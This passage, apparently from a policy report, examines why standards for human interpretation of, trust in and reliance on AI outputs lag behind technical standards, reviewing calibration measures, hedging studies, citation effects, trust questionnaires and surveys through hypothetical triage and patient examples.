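Ergonomists already handle variety among users by writing the context into the requirement, as ISO 9241-11 does for usability. A good result for nurses therefore can't be assumed to hold for patients. A horizontal standard could specify how to choose the participants, the tasks and the wrong outputs, and let each sector set the pass mark. NIST wants AI standards to be context-sensitive, and Zhao and Xu recommend separate standards for specific applications.

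Context is therefore a good reason not to set a single number for all AI products, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Daniel's program has no number, since that program has a known type of user, a narrow task and a fixed screen.

### Whether committees can keep up

An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, according to figures that NTIA cites. Providers may replace their models several times in that period, so a committee could finish a standard for products nobody uses any more. Zhao and Xu worry about this, and NIST says existing processes "may well struggle to keep up". The guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still in development more than three years after SC 42 agreed to ballot it.

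NIST's documentation draft came from a pilot project meant to speed up standards development by giving committees a draft to start from. NIST initially offered four topics: documentation of datasets and models, testing, technical measures for synthetic content, and terms for the parts of AI systems and the parties involved. The testing topic might touch on users, but none of the four is specifically about how people interpret or act on outputs.

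The fast pace of AI development is a weak explanation for why there are so few standards about people, because it affects every AI committee. SC 42 has still published dozens of standards, mostly about systems and organisations. If pace were the main obstacle, standards about people should arguably be easier to write, because a nurse's tendency to accept a suggested answer on a busy night probably changes more slowly than the software does. A test of how many deliberately wrong rankings a nurse corrects doesn't depend on how the program works inside.

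However, such test results go out of date. After an update, a provider can rerun an automated benchmark overnight, but repeating a user study means recruiting people again. The user's role can also change. In a 2026 keynote for an ANSI summit, Schlenoff, who works on standards for the IEEE's robotics society, distinguished between chatbots, whose users act on the answer; copilots, whose users approve each step; and agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves. A test of whether Ruth understands a reply about her leg would be little use for evaluating an agent that decides how urgent her problem is and books the appointment. The pace of change is a reason to keep tests general and to repeat them, which makes them more expensive, but it doesn't justify having no test.

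### Whether the right people are on the committee

The ISO 9241 series belongs to ergonomics, while SC 42 writes standards for AI. One explanation is that the people who know how to test users and the people who know how AI systems fail work on different documents, so neither group writes a test of people using AI. Zhao and Xu add that the disciplines have different vocabularies, methods and aims, and that AI developers may not see the psychological effects of their designs.

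While NIST was drafting its general risk framework, Endsley told the agency that interaction between people and AI goes "far beyond" explainability and bias. In 2024, SIIA proposed that NIST sort the risks in its generative AI profile under that framework's headings, and it put human-AI configuration under two of them, explainability and fairness. Daniel's habit of accepting whatever the program suggests fits neither heading well. He might accept a wrong ranking just as quickly if it came with an explanation, and he might do so equally for every group of patients.

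SC 42's output also partly fits the explanation. NIST counted SC 42's projects in June 2024 and found that 3 of the 28 published and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement. These covered topics such as data quality, classifier performance and the robustness of neural networks. None dealt with monitoring or measuring the effects of deployed systems on society.

But seven out of 61 is a small share for measurement of any kind. SC 42 was writing few tests of machines too, so the lack of tests on people may partly reflect the committee's focus on concepts and governance. The count is also more than two years old.

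The separation is not complete, either. The ergonomics series gained a technical report on intelligent systems in 2020, and SC 42 has since taken on human oversight and human-machine teaming. SC 42 also works on AI testing through a joint group with the software testing committee, and it could set up a similar group with ergonomists for tests with users. This would require enough members who wanted such a group, but no scientific breakthrough. The committee structure can't explain why members haven't pushed harder for it.

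### Who decides how much error is acceptable

Even with a perfect test, someone would have to decide what counts as passing. Suppose Daniel's program ranks 1,000 patients and gets 50 wrong. With one screen design, he corrects 45 of the wrong rankings but overturns 95 of the right ones. With another, he corrects 35 wrong rankings and overturns 10 right ones.

| | Wrong rankings he corrects (of 50) | Right rankings he overturns (of 950) |
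|---|---|---|
| First design | 45 | 95 |
| Second design | 35 | 10 |

The first design catches ten more of the program's mistakes but adds 85 of Daniel's own. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to leave a patient with a blood clot in the waiting room, compared with delaying everyone else by moving patients up the queue unnecessarily. Doctors, patients and hospital managers could agree on all four numbers and still choose different designs.

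NTIA reports that standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions and may not be equipped to do so. Their standards often specify how to measure a risk but not how much of it is too much. NTIA sees an advantage in this, since a standard without a threshold stays relevant longer. But the public then can't assume that a compliant product is acceptably safe, so a law or regulation has to set the limit. In a comment NTIA cites, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, gives the example of bias audits, where the standard may have to state how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender before the system counts as biased.

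It also matters who would help write the standards, and someone in Ruth's position is unlikely to take part. NTIA lists industry dominance among its concerns about AI standards. It calculated that the standards its commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700 to buy, and it found at least one draft that outsiders could read only through a membership body.

Companies and government also disagree about how much standards should address values. TechNet fears that social considerations will distract from consistent methods of evaluation. NIST wants standards to respond to these considerations and suggests looking for common ground in human rights agreements. Those agreements may help with discrimination, but they don't set a limit on how many wrong AI rankings a nurse may accept.

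NTIA documents the hesitation over values in AI standards generally. That hesitation may also have held back standards on reliance. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because over-reliance and under-reliance usually have to be traded off against each other.

The main weakness of the explanation is that standards bodies routinely set limits. ISO advises its committees to include limiting values, and standards in some other fields already set pass marks for tests with ordinary users. Every safety limit involves a judgement about harm, even if the committee presents it as a technical matter. A committee that can't agree on a limit could still require providers to measure and publish their results. The hospital could then compare the two designs and choose for itself.

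### Who pays for the tests

Tests with people cost money, and a bad result may cost more because the provider might have to redesign the product or add warnings that make people use it less. Companies may therefore have little reason to propose such tests, and they supply many of the experts who write standards. Of the explanations in this section, this one has the least direct evidence.

Industry's influence is easy to document. Companies and their trade groups make up more than half of the names on the list of commenters on NIST's draft plan. SIIA raised concerns about cost, complaining that the draft generative AI profile marked over 315 actions as "foundational" and asking whether some would unreasonably burden small and medium-sized firms. It also said that system designers couldn't feasibly carry out actions such as disclosures to end users and monitoring after release. If the designers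 can't do these things and the hospital doesn't, nobody will find out how Daniel uses the program.

None of this shows opposition to user tests. SIIA's most specific complaints are about audits, data sharing and tracing where content came from, and Business Roundtable praised NIST's commitment to human-centred, performance-based standards. One could infer from companies' interests that they avoid user tests because the results might reduce use, but nothing in the letters from SIIA, TechNet and Business Roundtable confirms this.

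Government has incentives too. NIST's information technology laboratory said in its March 2026 slides that its goal is to "strengthen trust in AI, accelerate its adoption" and expand American dominance in the field. Tests of how much people rely on AI don't always serve that goal, since they may show that people already trust a product too much.

The burdens of a standard on user behaviour would be visible immediately, while the benefits would be hard to prove. Lane finds very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their aims, and describes the literature for emerging technologies such as AI as "even more scarce or nonexistent". One reason she gives is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal. Most standards bodies don't track what happens afterwards, according to NIST, and download and sales figures are weak evidence of whether anyone follows the document.

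Lane proposes evaluating AI standards the way economists evaluate social programmes, by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose some hospitals adopt a standard on oversight, and over the next year the share of wrong rankings that their nurses accept falls from 30% to 20%. If the share also fell from 30% to 24% in hospitals without the standard, perhaps because every nurse had more practice, the standard's estimated effect is only four of the ten points. Even that could be too high if the more careful hospitals chose to adopt the standard, since they might have improved faster anyway.

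Evaluations could also measure the wrong thing. Lane includes public trust among the goals of AI standards, and if an evaluation recorded only whether trust had risen, nurses becoming more willing to accept wrong rankings would count as a success.

According to Lane, hardly anyone has shown that the technical standards work either, so a lack of proven benefits can't explain why standards about people are less developed than standards about systems.

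HFES's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025) rejects the premise that attention to users is bad for business. It calls user-centred design "a highly successful business approach", cites a McKinsey study of several industries, and says adoption depends on whether AI can gain people's trust. This is persuasive for ordinary usability, because customers notice when a product is confusing, but they are less likely to notice over-reliance. A screen that lets Daniel accept a ranking with one tap will feel quick and pleasant whether or not the ranking is right.

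The commercial case is stronger where the buyer pays for the mistakes. A hospital that may have to compensate a patient for a missed clot has good reason to ask how many errors nurses catch with each product, but Ruth has no purchasing department to ask for her. A standard could also help companies that would like to run user tests but fear losing customers to cheaper rivals, because it would give customers a reason to expect the same tests from every company.

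### What better measurement would leave unsolved

If researchers agreed on a cheap, repeatable test of how many wrong AI outputs people catch and how many right ones they reject, the argument that the topic isn't ready for standards would largely disappear. NIST would then have good grounds to move the topic to its first tier. Differences in context could be handled by running the test separately in each sector. The pace of change in AI would matter less if providers could afford to repeat the test after every major update, although agents would need a different version. The committees would still be separate, but they would have a specific test to work on together.

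Even with a reliable test, the disputes over values and incentives would remain, and both might get worse. While the measurements are poor, a committee can put off deciding whether catching 35 mistakes out of 50 is enough, and a company can dismiss a low score as an artefact of the test. If the test were reliable, the committee would have to choose a level or openly leave that to someone else, and a company with a low score would have a stronger motive to oppose publication. Research can't settle either dispute, so a regulator, or a buyer large enough to insist, would have to decide what level to require.

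## Interpretation: what people take an output to mean

Testers have to agree on what to measure before anyone can decide what level of understanding to require. For interpretation, they can ask someone who has just read an output what it means, how much certainty it expresses, and what it does not cover. Someone who has understood the correct reply to Ruth can say that she should have her leg examined today, that the chatbot called a clot possible but did not diagnose one, and that it could not examine her leg or see her medical records.

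People can get one of these wrong and the others right. Daniel might read "non-urgent" correctly and know how often such rankings are wrong, but not realise that the program received no information about Ruth's flight.

### How interpretation differs from explainability and trust

Explainability concerns how a system reached its output, while interpretation concerns what a person takes the output to mean. Many chatbots now display a "reasoning trace", the text a model generates before its answer, and people easily mistake a readable trace for an explanation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They took traces for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If that sentence changed, the removed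 one had influenced it. Then 80 people tried to pick the influential sentence out of four, and succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the sentence that contained the numbers. The problems were easy for educated adults, so these readers could probably follow the arithmetic, but they still didn't know how the model had used the text.

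Trust is harder to separate from interpretation, because similar questions measure different things. "How sure does the chatbot seem?" measures interpretation, while the answer to "How likely is it to be right?" also depends on what the reader thinks of chatbots and already knows about the subject. If Ruth believes that chatbots send everybody to the doctor, she might answer 90% to the first question and 30% to the second. Most of the experiments in this section measured judgments of correctness, trust or preference, so they are indirect evidence about interpretation.

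### The calibration gap and discrimination

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each answer letter, and the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as its confidence. Users normally don't see this number, so they have to infer the model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures to compare the model's confidence with the confidence people infer.

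The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence does. To calculate it, a tester:

1. records a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was right
2. groups together the answers with similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%
3. finds the difference, in each group, between the average confidence and the share of right answers
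4. averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight

The result is the calibration error. The tester calculates it once for the model's confidence and once for people's, and the gap is the difference between the two.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one. The score is the share of pairs in which the right answer received more confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

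Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. Amir and Beth read the answers and estimate how likely each one is to be right.

| | Confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 80% on five answers, four of them right; 40% on the other five, two of them right | 0 points | 0.71 |
| Amir | 60% on every answer | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Beth | 95% on each right answer, 85% on each wrong one | 37 points | 1.00 |

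Amir has no calibration gap, but he can't tell which answers to doubt, so he can't filter out the wrong ones by requiring more confidence before he acts. Beth ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but she is far too confident overall. She will follow all four wrong answers if she acts on anything above 80%, but none of them if she learns to act only above 90%.

Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, which can hide a problem. If a model's confidence is ten points below its accuracy and its readers' confidence is ten points above it, both have an error of ten and the gap between the two errors is zero. The tester should therefore also report whether people were overconfident or underconfident.

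The gap also depends on how the tester obtains the model's confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several methods on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy best, and the numbers it gave when asked for its confidence matched it worst. Commercial providers often don't release the internal probabilities, but a hospital can still calculate Daniel's calibration error and discrimination, because it only needs his estimates and a record of which rankings were right.

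### What people think language models know

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

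In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' own confidence had a discrimination score of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly due to overconfidence.

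The overconfidence may reflect the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to chatbots being right most of the time would look overconfident on such a set, even if their expectations suited everyday use. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor discrimination, because that score doesn't depend on someone's overall level of confidence.

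In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants were most confident when the answer was worded as "sure" and least confident when it was worded as "not sure". Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also produced more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which produced more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text didn't help people spot wrong answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

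A provider could therefore make its product seem more reliable just by making it wordier. It might do so without meaning to, since Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on people's preferences favours long, convincing explanations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Longer answers tended to win, though less so for simple factual questions.

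Finally, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. Both gaps were narrower among these responses. This only simulates a chatbot that consistently words its answers this way, because nobody in the experiment used one. Whether showing uncertainty also reduces over-reliance is a separate question.

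All three models are now old. The effect of length comes from the readers, so it may well persist with current models, but the sizes of the gaps could be quite different.

### How readers turn words into probabilities

It is easy to tell that "I am sure" is stronger than "I am not sure", but much harder to know how strong "a clot is possible" will sound. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when it is severe. A blood clot is rarer than a strained muscle but much more serious, so its rarity could lower Ruth's estimate while its severity could raise it.

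Averages hide how much people differ in what they take a phrase to mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles a table of what people mean by phrases such as "likely", to compare them with language models. In one older study, people put "likely" at 72% on average. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%, which the table reduces to 70%. The two figures are close, even though half of the people in the second study gave a number outside that range.

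*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people agree enough on what five phrases mean, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", for medicine and intelligence work to use them as a standard scale. "Possible" is one of the five. A committee adopting the list should first check how much agreement counts as enough.

Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers with different hedges and give a range, instead of a single number, for the probability that the model seemed to assign to its answer. This question is about interpretation itself, unlike the one Steyvers and colleagues asked. The average range was 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. A provider that translates a hedge word for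 word may therefore change how confident the answer sounds.

The study has limitations that matter for a standard. It had at most ten readers per language, and a language model wrote the hedges, so some of the differences between languages may come from the phrases rather than the readers. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave a very confident phrase a minimum probability below 40%, or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60%. This reasonably removes careless participants, but may also remove people who honestly misread the phrase, and a safety test needs to count them.

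Showing uncertainty with numbers or colours doesn't necessarily prevent misreading. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people the same answers to medical questions, with uncertainty shown for the whole answer, for each step of the argument, for each word, or not at all. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The displays for whole answers and for steps didn't, and they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Word shading may have increased agreement because it is easy to misread. It reflects how probable each word was, so "calf" could be shaded only because "leg" was also likely, even if there was little uncertainty about the blood clot itself. Readers might also take the unshaded words as confirmed.

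Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Highlighting uncertain passages in orange lowered trust in AI search results, as one would hope. Adding green highlighting to confident passages reduced this effect, but trust stayed lower than for text without highlighting. Readers may have taken the colours as a general warning.

### Citations and displayed reasoning

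A citation should mean that the cited source supports the claim. Li and Aral found that references raised trust about as much when they were invalid or made up as when they were real. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a somewhat different result. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. But people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The random links came from other participants' questions, so a link about football under an answer about tax would have looked obviously wrong. An invented reference on the right topic is harder to spot. Participants checked the citations on just under 10% of the answers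 that had any.

In the votes collected by Miroyan and colleagues, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones. This correlation doesn't hold everywhere. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred fewer but more varied citations. None of these four studies reports asking readers which claim they thought a source supported. A tester could ask this, which would measure interpretation more directly than a trust rating does.

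Displayed reasoning gives readers much more text to misread. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
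| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but in groups this small, four percentage points is about four judgements. Readers also rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

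Readers' preferences are a poor guide in other formats too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of displaying reasoning with 50 participants, and planted a single error in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust mostly depended on whether readers agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Reasoning can also convey uncertainty that the provider may not have intended. In the very small study behind *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for visualising reasoning traces, repeated self-checks and hesitations made some readers more doubtful.

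### Hard cases

**A summary can be true and still mislead.** Suppose a hospital scans Ruth's leg and sends her home with a letter. The letter reports no clot in the thigh or behind the knee, and asks her to come back in a week for a second scan because the first can miss a clot in the calf. She asks a chatbot to summarise the letter, and it replies that the scan found no clot in her thigh or behind her knee and that the hospital was happy for her to go home. Ruth concludes that she is fine and skips the second scan. If a tester asks how likely the summary is to be accurate, she can say 95% and be right, which helps her scores on both measures. The tester will find the misunderstanding only by asking her what she needs to do next and checking her answer against the letter instead of the summary.

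A general disclaimer wouldn't have helped her much. Gentile argues in *Exploring user interaction challenges with large language models* that warnings such as "this tool may occasionally be incorrect" are too vague, and that the interface should state specific limits. Here it would have been useful to warn her that the summary leaves out the follow-up instructions.

**Readers may skip a hedge altogether.** If Ruth never reads the sentence "I can't rule out a clot", the provider's choice of wording makes no difference. Asking people whether they remember a hedge isn't enough to tell whether they noticed it, because some will say yes without having seen it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 79% of the people who saw a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent recalled it afterwards. But 29.5% of the control group remembered a label identifying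 the chatbot as an AI, which they had never been shown. Suppose 60% of readers recall a hedge, and 30% "recall" it when it wasn't there. Then only about 43% actually noticed it, and the other 17% would have said yes anyway.

A better test shows half the readers a reply with the hedge and the other half the same reply without it. If both groups think the chatbot is equally sure, the hedge has not made it seem less sure, even if readers remember the hedge. Steyvers and colleagues found large effects of this kind, but their hedges came at the start of the explanation. A hedge in the last line of a long reply could have a much smaller effect. Making it more prominent may not be enough. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study of 52 people, found no significant effect of a disclaimer's position or bolding, and some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The sample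 is too small to settle whether prominence matters.

**An expert and a novice can read the same sentence differently.** To Daniel, "clot unlikely" means that a blood test comes next, because emergency departments commonly use the phrase that way. Ruth could take it to mean that she can go home. If the provider wrote the sentence for nurses, the mistake is showing it to patients. A sentence therefore needs a separate comprehension score for each group of readers.

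It's less clear how to define the groups. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the models' answers on it. Palod and colleagues asked about each problem separately. Without an explanation, people who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. A tester should probably ask what readers know about the specific content rather than rely on how expert they feel.

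### What a clause could ask a tester to record

A clause on interpretation could start as a process requirement, with no pass mark. It could ask the tester to record:

- who the intended readers are, how the tester recruited them, and the results for each group
- the full output as readers saw it, including its layout, links and any displayed reasoning
- the correct answers to the three questions, fixed before the test and taken from the facts or the source document
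- what readers think the output tells them to do and what it leaves out, in their own words
- the lowest and highest probability they think the system gives its answer, and separately how likely they think it is to be right
- their calibration error, its direction and their discrimination, along with the share of wrong outputs in the test
- the same figures for the model's own confidence, if the provider can supply it, and the method used to obtain it
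- the results of a comparison group that saw the output without the hedge, citation or reasoning under test
- how many readers the tester excluded, and why

Measuring calibration and discrimination requires a set of outputs, some right and some wrong. For a single fixed message, such as an instruction to call an ambulance, the tester can omit both measures and report the share of readers who correctly stated what to do.

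## Trust: what people believe about the system

Most researchers who study trust in AI treat it as an attitude, following Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of why people depend too much or too little on machines. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition covers trust in people as well as in machines.

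### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Earlier researchers disagreed about what trust is. In 1967, the psychologist Rotter called it an expectation that other people will keep their word. In 1995, the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called it a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Others used the word for the resulting behaviour. Lee and See reconciled these definitions with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill can affect whether they rely on a system they trust.

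*Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects the 1995 and 2004 definitions through perceived risk. People weigh their attitude against the risk, and this determines how willing they are to act. Ruth might have the same opinion of her chatbot whether she asks about a recipe or her leg, but follow its advice only on the recipe.

Some philosophers argue that people can trust only something capable of good will, so they can merely rely on AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that even if this is right, people treat AI as something they can trust. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This attitude matters for a standard even if it is a philosophical mistake.

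Trust can be higher or lower than a system deserves. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

At work as well as at home, people don't always rely on the systems they trust or trust the ones they rely on. Suppose Daniel trusts the triage program, but four patients arrive at once and he doesn't use it because typing in their symptoms would take longer than examining them. Now suppose he thinks the program is bad at judging leg pain, but 20 people are waiting and the hospital requires a written justification for every ranking a nurse changes. He accepts Ruth's ranking without trusting it. In the hospital's records, his decision looks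 the same as that of a colleague who trusts the program completely. Daniel already knows the program's limitations, so the hospital would have to change its rule rather than give him a course on them.

### Several kinds of trust

Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI has more than one part. People judge whether a system is competent and whether it seems honest and well-intentioned. Ruth could believe that the chatbot knows a lot about medicine but suspect that it steers people towards clinics that pay the provider, and making it more accurate wouldn't remove that suspicion.

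Trust also depends on which system people have in mind and who they are. In one review that Everett and colleagues cite, average trust was 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. They warn that such gaps may partly reflect differences in sampling and in how people answer questionnaires.

A person may trust the same system more when it suits them. People are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust if they benefit from it, and more likely to trust AI when they already find a task demanding. At the end of a long shift, Daniel has a motive to believe a program that lets him move on to the next patient. Everett and colleagues say motivated trust has received less attention than other kinds of trust, but it matters for standards because a test with rested volunteers could miss it.

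### What trust questionnaires ask

Researchers can't observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they mostly measure it with questionnaires. *Measuring trust* (Alsaid, Li and colleagues, 2023) collects 46 of them, including 27 for automation. The longest has 40 items and several have only one. AI researchers most often use the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements, five negative and seven positive, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Everett and colleagues compare it with 11 other scales, which vary in content.

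| Scale | Items | Example of what people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | "The system is deceptive" |
| Human–computer trust scale | 12 | Whether the system will act in their best interest |
| Human–computer trust | 25 | Whether they believe its advice without being certain it is correct |
| Trust perception scale for robots | 40 | How often the robot will "function successfully", as a percentage |
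| AI trust score | 4 | Whether they understand how and when to use the feature |
| Trust in AI scale | 30 | Whether they are careful when using the system |

Understanding when to use a feature is closer to interpretation than to trust. The item about believing advice without being certain it is correct is more worrying, because agreeing with it raises the trust score but also describes someone who is likely to over-rely on the system. A provider could raise this score by encouraging people to stop checking the advice.

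Scores from different scales therefore can't be compared. If one vendor reports 5.8 out of 7 on the Jian scale and another reports 80% on the robot scale, a hospital can't tell which product nurses trust more. Converting both scores to percentages wouldn't help, because the nurses answered different questions.

### How researchers validate a scale

Validation means checking whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, did this for the Jian scale with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one of the two systems performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot gave answers such as "the number 50 is bigger than 5000", and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers replaced the word "system"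 with "AI" in the questionnaire and checked several things:

- **Structure:** whether the answers group together as the theory predicts. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, but a model with two separate factors fitted the answers better.
- **Reliability:** whether people answer related items consistently. On a common measure of consistency, where 1 is the maximum, the trust items scored 0.94 and the distrust items 0.88.
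- **Relation to other measures:** trust had a correlation of 0.85 with a questionnaire about trust in the particular situation, but only 0.41 with positive mood.
- **Sensitivity:** whether scores change when the system does. The difference between good and bad performance accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores.

Trust and distrust should be scored separately because a combined score can hide differences between people. Suppose Daniel averages 6 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items, because the program is excellent with chest pain and poor with legs. Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items, which would give him 4.3. A colleague with no strong opinion, who averages 4 for trust and 3.2 for distrust, would also get 4.3.

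The two-factor model still missed one of the thresholds the researchers used for a good fit. Negative statements tend to group together in questionnaires on any subject, so some of the separation between the two factors may come from the wording.

The videos were an easy test of sensitivity because they contrasted systems that made no mistakes with systems that made absurd ones. The study didn't test whether trust falls when a program goes from 95% right to 90%, which a hospital would want to know. The participants also had nothing to lose, although vulnerability is part of the definition of trust.

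A trust scale needs to be validated again when its wording changes or it is used for a new type of product. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the original items, and say that researchers rarely check the new version. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5, How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, tried the 12-item human–computer trust scale on 122 people in preparation for a study of chatbots. They found three groups of items, while the scale's developers had found four. The difference could be due to chance because the sample was small, but a committee that names a scale in a standard should still require validation for the type of product under test.

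### NIST's formula for user trust

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a NIST draft, tried to make trust measurable by treating it as the product of three quantities: the user's general readiness to trust AI, the quality of the user experience, and the system's technical trustworthiness as the user perceives it.

Perceived technical trustworthiness covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The user weights each one by how much it matters in the situation, and the weights add up to 1. To calculate perceived technical trustworthiness, one divides each characteristic's measured value by the perceived risk, multiplies the result by the characteristic's weight, and adds up the nine products.

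Suppose Daniel cares only about accuracy, which he weights at 0.6, and explainability, which he weights at 0.4. The program measures 0.9 on accuracy and 0.5 on explainability. If the risk is 1, its perceived technical trustworthiness is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74. Multiplying that by 0.9 for user experience and 0.8 for his readiness to trust puts his trust in the program at about 0.53. If the risk doubles, his trust halves. This fits NIST's example from its May 2021 announcement of the draft, in which people might trust a music program but not a cancer program with the same scores.

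The draft treats trust as a probability, but its formula can give values above 1. If Daniel's perceived risk were 0.5, the technical part alone would come to 1.48. Because the formula adds up the characteristics, good privacy can make up for poor safety, which few patients would accept. Stanton and Jensen also left open how to measure the weights and the risk.

The formula's most serious problem as the basis for a standard is that it estimates how much people trust a system, but not how much they should. A more pleasant screen raises the estimate just as better accuracy does. The formula may well describe accurately how people form trust, but its estimate would make a poor target.

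Stanton and Jensen described the multiplication as illustrative, and Stanton asked for research that could test the model. NIST took comments until 30 July 2021 and withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. The withdrawal notice gives no reason and names no replacement.

### What people say in surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, is one of the largest surveys on trust in AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG helped fund the work, but the university team conducted it independently. Respondents first read a definition of AI, then answered questions about generative AI, healthcare AI, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general, assigned at random.

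The headline result was that 54% of people were "wary" about trusting AI. This seems to include people who were unsure as well as those who were unwilling, since the summary describes the same finding in richer countries as "unwilling or unsure". The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), said that more than half were "unwilling", which makes opposition sound firmer than it was.

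| | Trust AI | Accept its use | Use it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 46% | 72% | 66% |
| Advanced economies | 39% | 65% | 58% |
| Emerging economies | 57% | 84% | 80% |

Since 54% were wary and 66% were regular users, at least 20% must have been both. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone asked about AI in hiring could distrust it for that purpose and still use a chatbot every day. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effects on society. Work may add pressure to use AI, since half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't.

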